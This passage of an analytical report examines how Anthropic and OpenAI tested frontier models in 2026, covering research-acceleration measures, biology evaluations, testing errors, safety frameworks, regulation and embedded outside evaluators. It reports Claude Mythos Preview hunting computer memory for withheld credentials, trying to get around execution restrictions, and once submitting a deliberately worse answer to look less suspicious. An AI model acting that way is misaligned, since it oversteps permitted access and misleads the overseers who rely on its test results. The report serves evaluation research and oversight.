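With the suite saturated, Anthropic turned to the overall trend in its models' abilities. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The method puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so it can estimate a model's ability even if the model has been run on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic then divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. If the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 25, the ratio would be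 2.5.

The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the start of the recent period. Anthropic had intended the measure as a new way to rule out the danger, since AI could not have sped up progress if progress had not sped up at all. But progress had sped up, so the test could not rule out the danger the first time Anthropic used it.

The company therefore had to argue that something else had caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public, because the research details are sensitive. It also pointed out that the rise leading up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, and that nobody had yet seen how Mythos Preview would affect the development of its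 successors. That is a fair reason not to attribute the acceleration to Mythos Preview, but it also means that the measure can detect a dangerous model only after people have used it for some time.

Saturation affects this measure too. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score had a wide margin of error. An index built from many tests stays useful longer than any single test, but it still needs a supply of difficult ones.

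### Staff surveys and daily use

Anthropic also asked staff to estimate how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about four times. Anthropic argued that progress had sped up by less than this, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the overall speedup was less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported.

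Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles progress, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies progress by about 1.3. If the power were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double progress. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a quantity Anthropic estimated itself and on people's impressions of their own productivity.

In a second survey, 18 staff judged whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on scaffolds. If the 18 were a random sample, one positive answer would be compatible with anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of all staff thinking it already could.

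In the same kind of survey for Opus 4.6, two of 16 staff said that the model could already replace such a researcher, and three said that it probably could within three months. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic suspected that similar conversations would lower the numbers for Mythos Preview, but it did not hold them.

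The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings. But Anthropic doesn't describe following up with the eleven who had said no, some of whom could have misunderstood the question in the other direction. If Anthropic checked only the alarming answers, any corrections could only make the result more reassuring.

Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people answered positively for Opus 4.6 and about 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. The survey results were therefore similar for the two models, although their automated test scores differed clearly. A sample this small could easily miss a real change. Or the staff may have been judging qualities that had improved less than the test scores, since the weaknesses they reported in both models included poor taste and trouble managing a week of loosely defined work.

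Anthropic based its decision mainly on daily use of the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes these decisions, judged from conversations with staff and from watching research that the model was not close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. The card gives examples of the model's failures. When asked a factual question about Anthropic's programming interface, Mythos Preview gave two confident and contradictory answers. The first was right, but the model determined this only when the user told it to run a test. In a technical tutorial it made four factual errors, some of which remained after the user's requests to check its work.

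This evidence is much closer to the job in question than the kernel task. It also reflects serious elicitation. Anthropic reports that several full-time employees had worked for months on faults of this kind, and it did not expect better prompts or tools to remove them in general. However, anyone who looks for failures can find some in any model, and a few examples can't show how often the model fails. Outsiders also can't repeat the officer's judgement.

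In the early weeks, informal reports also overstated what Mythos Preview had done. Some staff claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that it followed up only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported.

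Outside testers gave an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview a problem from unpublished machine-learning research. The snapshot rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find the same four. The task gave quick, clear feedback, which suits AI models better than most research does. But the testers had too little time to let the model run many experiments, and they regarded their results as lower bounds.

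Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the AI research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. A fixed test suite would have made that conclusion easier to check, but Anthropic's suite could no longer support it. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz had already written in February, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic's process was "breaking down", though he agreed with the release of Opus 4.6.

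### Biology tests and expert studies

In biology, Anthropic used both automated tests and slower studies with experts. The automated tests included two long virology tasks and a set of virology questions with images. In the slower studies, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and biologists wrote plans with its assistance.

| Evidence | Anthropic's benchmark | Result | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
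| First long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.81 | yes |
| Second long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.94 | yes |
| Virology questions with images | expert average of 0.221 | 0.574 | yes |
| Experts' rating of the help, for known weapons | median of at least 2 out of 4 | 2 | yes |
| Experts' rating of the help, for novel weapons | a third of experts give 4 | none did | no |
| Plans by biologists using the model | average below 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 | no |

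The automated scores look more alarming than the plans do, but some of the expert work was consistent with the automated tests. The experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time. That reached Anthropic's benchmark for help with known weapons. Two biology experts gave a 3, meaning the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

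The written plans produced the clearest disagreement. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to plan a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 in an earlier group using Opus 4.6, and they did significantly better than people with only the internet. Their best plan still had two. The model working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs, so the biologists do not seem to have added much.

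Anthropic had earlier set the benchmark at 4.5 critical failures, which Mythos Preview would have met. It lowered the figure to 1.8 in the Opus 4.6 card after further analysis and advice from experts. The change made no difference to the models it had tested by then, though it looks convenient in hindsight. Groups using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had averaged 5.6 and 6.6 critical failures, too many to meet even the earlier benchmark.

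A simple calculation supports the stricter figure of 1.8. If the 18 failures are equally likely and independent, about 15% of plans contain none when the average is 1.8, compared with about 0.6% when it is 4.5. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 corresponds to 0.7%. These percentages are rough because real mistakes tend to cluster, but if a model can reach a benchmark while almost all its plans fail, reaching it is weak evidence of danger.

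### Why the results differed

The simplest explanation is that the automated tests were too easy. They set clear problems, and a model could reach their benchmarks without a perfect score, whereas one serious mistake can ruin a plan. Experts found that the model preferred complicated methods to simple ones, was as confident about speculation as about established steps, and elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. A model has few chances to elaborate on a bad idea when the test supplies a sensible problem.

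The first long virology task was also poor at ranking models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and smaller model, had scored 0.89 on it, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported the highest score from several snapshots and from versions with and without safety training. This is a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of a model's capability, but a model can then pass a benchmark by 0.01 through luck.

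Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study of eight developers, found that public biology benchmarks saturated quickly and left out many of the complications of real work. Epoch AI considered a poor score reassuring but a good one highly ambiguous, as with a rule-out test. On this view, Mythos Preview's high scores were not strong evidence that it was dangerous.

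The expert studies may also have underestimated the model. Twelve people working for 16 hours cannot represent everyone who might use it, and a determined group could spend months improving a plan and asking other specialists to check it. In the separate red-teaming exercise, most experts worked with the model until they had a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps still took a lot of outside expertise. A plan with two critical failures is useless as written, but someone who could recognise the failures might repair them.

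A novice probably couldn't recognise the model's mistakes. Several experts thought that the model helped most in subjects where the user knew least. One of them warned that people may get this impression because they can't see its mistakes outside their own field. If so, even experts can rate the model too highly in subjects they don't know well.

The first explanation probably accounts for more of the difference, because the model made its critical mistakes both with people and alone. But five solo runs can't rule out that a better scaffold would have reduced those mistakes.

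Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it did not have to settle the question because it applied its classifiers and access controls anyway. For novel weapons, it relied on the experts and concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. Ten other biologists had each produced a plan for a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

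One automated test for novel weapons had suggested greater capability. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, to test how well models could design biological sequences. Dyno had given the same task to 57 skilled people. Mythos Preview's average result was in the top quarter of the human results but below the best. The data were unpublished, so memorised answers can't explain this. But the task measures only one skill that a weapons programme might need, and running such a programme would take far more.

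Anthropic also conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave relevant groups "significant help", the wording of its threshold. It interpreted the threshold as something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text, which it did the following month. The interpretation is reasonable, since almost any useful tool would meet the threshold if read literally. But it made the outcome of the expert studies depend on how the company read its own rule.

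### A laboratory trial with novices

None of Anthropic's biology tests required anyone to enter a laboratory, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that did. It is probably the trial Karnofsky mentioned in February, since the results came out that month. The researchers gave 77 novices access to language models and another 76 access to the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed three core stages of a virology workflow.

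Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five with the internet (6.6%). AI reduced the success rate by an estimated one fifth, approximately, but with only nine successes in all, the results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial shows that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out that they helped.

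The study found some signs that AI helped with individual tasks. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of five tasks. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers compared the groups on several tasks. With four independent comparisons, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 10% of the time.

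*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, where access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one long virology task, however, people with and without AI did about equally well. The researchers suspected this was because they had given everyone the most important scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, a good part of what AI offers a novice is help finding the right information, which matters less when the hard part is using it.

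METR (2026) published an account by someone who helped run the laboratory trial. Before it began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Judging by that score, the models should have helped beginners enormously, but they did not do so in the trial. This supports the view that biology benchmarks overstate what a novice can do with a model.

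It does so only for the models of mid-2025. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and was about to start using Mythos Preview internally. Such trials often don't fit a commercial model's release schedule. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by the same author, proposes running one about every six months to check the benchmarks, and says the main obstacle is finding skilled people to run them, not cost. A developer could then keep using fast tests at each release, with recent evidence of how far to trust them. But a correction measured on one generation of models may not suit the next, particularly if the newer models are better at guiding people through practical work.

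### The older snapshot

Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of the model, but its red teaming and trials with biologists took longer, so it used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot for them. Anthropic says automated scores gave it confidence that this snapshot's abilities were comparable to the released model's.

The quick tests were thus needed to show that the expert results still applied to the final model. This works if the quick tests can detect the differences that matter. The long virology tasks might not detect them, since an older model had outscored Mythos Preview on one of those tasks. AISI found a large difference in hacking performance between two snapshots of Mythos Preview. Having a few experts repeat part of their work on the final version would have been a more direct check.

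### Errors that Anthropic found late

Early in the card, Anthropic disclosed that, late in its testing, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic did not specify the oversights in that passage.

The most likely candidate for the first problem is a software bug. Some models can take in a million tokens at once, but the test software limited them to 200,000 by default. Anthropic reran the AI research tests for Opus 4.6 and corrected the scores, but did not change any of its earlier decisions. It also found that the grader for Cybench, the set of hacking tasks, had marked some correct answers as wrong. Both errors made models look weaker than they were, but Anthropic does not say that either was the problem it meant.

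Routine checks could have prevented both errors. Confirming a list of settings before each run would have caught the token limit error, and giving the grader a few known correct answers might have exposed the other. Such errors are easy to miss in an automated suite because a score that is slightly too low looks like any other score.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the reward code see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Training on such rewards could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good and reveals less. This matters for capability tests because testers read the reasoning to check whether a model is holding back. Anthropic found one run in which Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to an AI research task and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

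Time pressure may have contributed to problems of this kind. Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing the model and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

### One day of checks before staff use

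Anthropic also added a new internal check before giving staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview in February. It held the model back for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. These mostly examined how the model tended to behave rather than what it could do, but they allow another comparison between a fixed procedure and open-ended use.

The specialists found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and Anthropic let staff use it. Staff use then revealed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In some, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In others, it tried to get around restrictions on what it could run. Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviour.

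It gave several reasons. The behaviour was rare and appeared in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in automated tests. Only a small group had access to the model, which limited the variety of tasks it was given, and the short deadline led people to focus on the most obvious failures. Anthropic plans to keep the check, but to rehearse it on earlier snapshots and run more tests inside the tools its staff actually use.

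More testing before internal use might have found some of these problems, but probably not all. The incidents happened when staff gave the model real work, which nobody can fully reproduce in advance. Monitoring during use exposed them, and Anthropic then changed the model's training before sharing the final version.

### Later system cards in 2026

Anthropic avoided much of the difficulty for some later models by comparing them with a model it had already assessed. In its May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks therefore remained low with existing safeguards. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model.

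This is often a sensible use of routine tests, because they can show which of two models is stronger even if nobody knows what score would indicate danger. It also reserves slow expert studies for models that might change the answer. Comparing each new model with the strongest one already assessed, and not just with its predecessor, keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed.

However, the comparison depends on the earlier assessment, so if Anthropic underestimated Mythos Preview in April, its conclusion about Opus 4.8 may also be wrong. A saturated test can't show which of the two models is more capable. A model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task, as Sonnet 4.5 was on the first virology test, if that score can be trusted.

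The Opus 4.8 card still contained an error about the set-up. It gave a limit of one million tokens, but the budget had been unlimited. Anthropic corrected the passage six days after publishing the card.

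## Outside checks: critics, regulators and resident evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI design, run and interpret most of the tests they use to decide what to release. Outsiders see the scores, the company's conclusion and sometimes the pass marks. If the company concludes that a model isn't dangerous, outsiders have little evidence for judging whether it is right, because careful and careless searches can both find nothing.

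Suppose 5% of new models have a hidden dangerous ability, which a thorough team would find 70% of the time and a perfunctory team 10% of the time. The thorough team would report no danger for 96.5% of models, and the perfunctory team for 99.5%. The chance of ten clean reports is therefore 70% for the thorough team and 95% for the perfunctory one. An outsider who initially thought the two teams equally likely would, after ten clean reports, still put the chance that the team was thorough at 42%. To judge more reliably whether a team was thorough, outsiders need to know how it searched.

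### The 2025 critique of company reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims about safety. His main complaint was that the companies published scores, many of them high, and then stated that the model lacked dangerous abilities, usually without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion or what score would have changed their minds.

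In OpenAI's biology tests, for example, o3 matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four, and OpenAI did not explain why o3 was still below the High threshold. In its hacking tests, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but did not say how well it did. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic considered dangerous hacking ability ruled out.

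Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests drew too little performance from their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same part, and the gap between its score and Anthropic's was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

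He admitted that he had hand-picked his examples because the public information did not allow a systematic comparison. The examples show that large elicitation gaps occurred at leading companies, but not how common they were. DeepMind at least conceded the point about repeated attempts in its recalculation. OpenAI defended its fine-tuning practice that spring but did not address what its scores meant.

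By 2026 Anthropic had fixed much of the first problem. For Mythos Preview, it published its biology benchmarks and the reasoning behind its conclusions. Later events have supported the complaint about elicitation. A default token limit and a faulty grader both lowered scores, and an outsider could hardly have spotted either from the published numbers.

Publishing more reasoning also helps less if the public version expresses less doubt than the private one. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August put the acceleration from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in its private report. Its best guess was also slightly under twofold, and it suspected the true figure was lower, but it thought the acceleration could plausibly have passed twofold already. Outsiders learned of this doubt because METR had read the private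 report.

### Scoring the frameworks

A more systematic review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of framework and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

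Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low marks.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
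| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Even combined, the best practices in analysis and evaluation reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still developing.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed, a category that included open-ended red teaming. This is the most important finding for exploratory testing. The companies had named the abilities they would test for, typically weapons and hacking, but had set out no process for noticing others. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

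Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph on open-ended red teaming and changing nothing else, an example of what Power called decoupling. Anthropic's weeks of open-ended bug hunting with Mythos Preview, which its policy did not require, would have earned it little. Written commitments are still useful because they give outsiders something to check a company's conduct against. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification, which readers can notice only when the earlier wording was specific.

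### European and Californian rules

Rules in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their own frameworks.

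The code covers much of what routine tests tend to lose. Developers who sign it must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what likely attackers could manage. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

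California mostly requires disclosure. A large developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, including in models that only its staff use, and report how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use any. Under the law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

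OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) still relies on the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

| Subject | EU code | California law | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | state of the art, matched to likely attackers | no set standard | a single round gives a lower bound; OpenAI adds "appropriate safety margins" |
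| Open-ended testing | required | not required | no explicit commitment; expert red teaming can supply extra evidence |
| Outside evaluators | required, with exceptions | developer reports how far it used them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Time for testing | must be adequate | no minimum | no minimum |

The safety margins improve on the 2025 framework, which accepted that elicitation gives a lower bound but didn't promise to add anything to allow for that. OpenAI's example is treating a model as past a threshold when OpenAI can't rule out that the model has crossed it. But OpenAI doesn't say how large a margin is, and it refers to score levels set in advance without publishing them. Stein-Perlman's 2025 complaint therefore still applies to OpenAI.

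Automated tests also still take priority. Every covered model goes through the scalable suite before deployment. OpenAI considers expert red teaming and expensive outside evaluations when it analyses the results, but doesn't commit to either for every model. The public document summarises the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU code, so the full version may contain firmer commitments.

The fines may discourage precise commitments. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a good reason to write "may" where its researchers would have written "will". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes the aim of matching a determined adversary's elicitation, but the document OpenAI has designated as its framework under California law does not. The difference may have other causes, since the newer document covers more subjects more briefly.

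### Can a law require exploration?

A duty to explore could become a formality, a risk that the auditing rule on unpredictability already carries. A developer could give two red-teamers an afternoon to explore a model freely and file their notes as "open-ended testing". Ontario's experience with surgical checklists suggests that some organisations would do little more than that.

OpenAI's response to the law is mixed evidence. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework set no thresholds for self-replication or sandbagging. The 2026 document has tiers for loss of control, and the higher ones cover models that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test or acquire resources against active countermeasures. Although OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, the document, which was written to meet legal requirements, restores thresholds for a subject that had lost them.

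The same document has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tiers under it. OpenAI explains that its methods are at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be right, but the section also shows that a required heading can have very little under it.

Legislators can require the conditions exploration needs, such as skilled people, several weeks, a helpful-only model and permission to follow up surprising results, but they can't require good ideas. They could ask for the working records. People who are exploring abandon attempts, change tools and try things nobody had planned, so their notes should differ from one model to the next, while a perfunctory team's notes would be much the same each time. A company could fabricate records, but that would be fraud, which is harder to defend than a generous reading of the word "adequate".

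A legal duty would probably lead to some exploration at companies that would otherwise do none. The quality of that exploration depends more on who does it and how much freedom they have, and companies have begun to let outsiders take part.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also miss the company's monitoring and procedures, on which many risks depend. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

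Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started hosting resident evaluators from METR. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators.

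METR had begun its first large assessment under high access in August, before the announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding some fifteen interviews and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 27 person-weeks, far more than METR could do in its three weeks with o3. But the assessment investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and did not try to draw out a dangerous ability.

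OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, each for a narrower job.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six staff, employee-like | risk assessments of Anthropic's models and development | no veto; some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six staff for four months | whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | two reports; redactions |
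| METR at OpenAI | versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
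| Goodfire at OpenAI | the internal workings of models | problems in training and alignment | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. According to Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

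*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

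Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

### Which losses residents could repair

Resident evaluators can help most with fidelity. They can study versions of a model that outsiders would otherwise never see, in the setting where staff use it, and they don't have to guess whether an old snapshot resembles the released model. The worst behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions appeared during real work at Anthropic, where a resident might have seen it.

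Resident evaluators could also restore some of the inventiveness that routine tests lose. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and change its searches and elicitation experiments as it learns, which is very close to an exploratory probe. Apollo's team has four agreed questions and Transluce's has selected material to review, so both have some room for surprises, but less than METR.

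Six evaluators at a company that releases several models a year can't spend months eliciting each model's capabilities. They may do more good by checking the developer's own elicitation, since reading the logs could reveal a wrong token limit or a model that stopped too early. METR's guidelines already describe this kind of log review.

A more basic limitation is that OpenAI's first four assessments mostly concern alignment and safeguards, meaning what a model tends to do and whether the company would catch it. They don't measure how much the model could help someone make a pathogen. The two subjects overlap at sandbagging, because a model that subverts its developers might also hide an ability in a test. Otherwise, a resident could complete an excellent assessment without fixing the gaps in OpenAI's biology tests. Anthropic's arrangements look broader, since Accenture's work will include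 red teaming models and testing safeguards.

### Doubts about independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Under the rules for accountants, Gyges argues, METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves.

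Funding is another concern. Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment from the company for this work, although METR received free tokens from Anthropic and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Much of the field's funding comes from donors connected with effective altruism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluators have close ties to those donors and to the industry, and that people move among these groups.

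The evaluators have tried to set standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that are not owned or governed by any AI company, have no other significant business with one, and keep full editorial control. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Critics may reasonably ask how this arrangement fits the letter's conditions.

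The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also doubts that any such standard can address the influence of future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pays or threatens anyone. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies shaped how it worked.

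Unlike the plants under Gujarat's new rules, AI companies still choose their evaluators and decide what the evaluators see. Having METR, Apollo and Transluce inside the same company comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks, but only where their subjects overlap.

The best evidence against capture is that METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the research threshold, and suggested that the company's public wording could have been more informative. But METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator wants to report that a profitable model is dangerous.

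Redaction is the more immediate problem. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about research acceleration. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's interpretation of the missing evidence.

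The British Parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and declined to supply the unredacted report. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Outsiders had faced the same problem on a smaller scale in 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions its review depended on, but couldn't publish the answers.

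Fixed tests have the advantage that anyone with the benchmark and access to the model can rerun them and dispute the score, whereas nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat those eleven weeks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.
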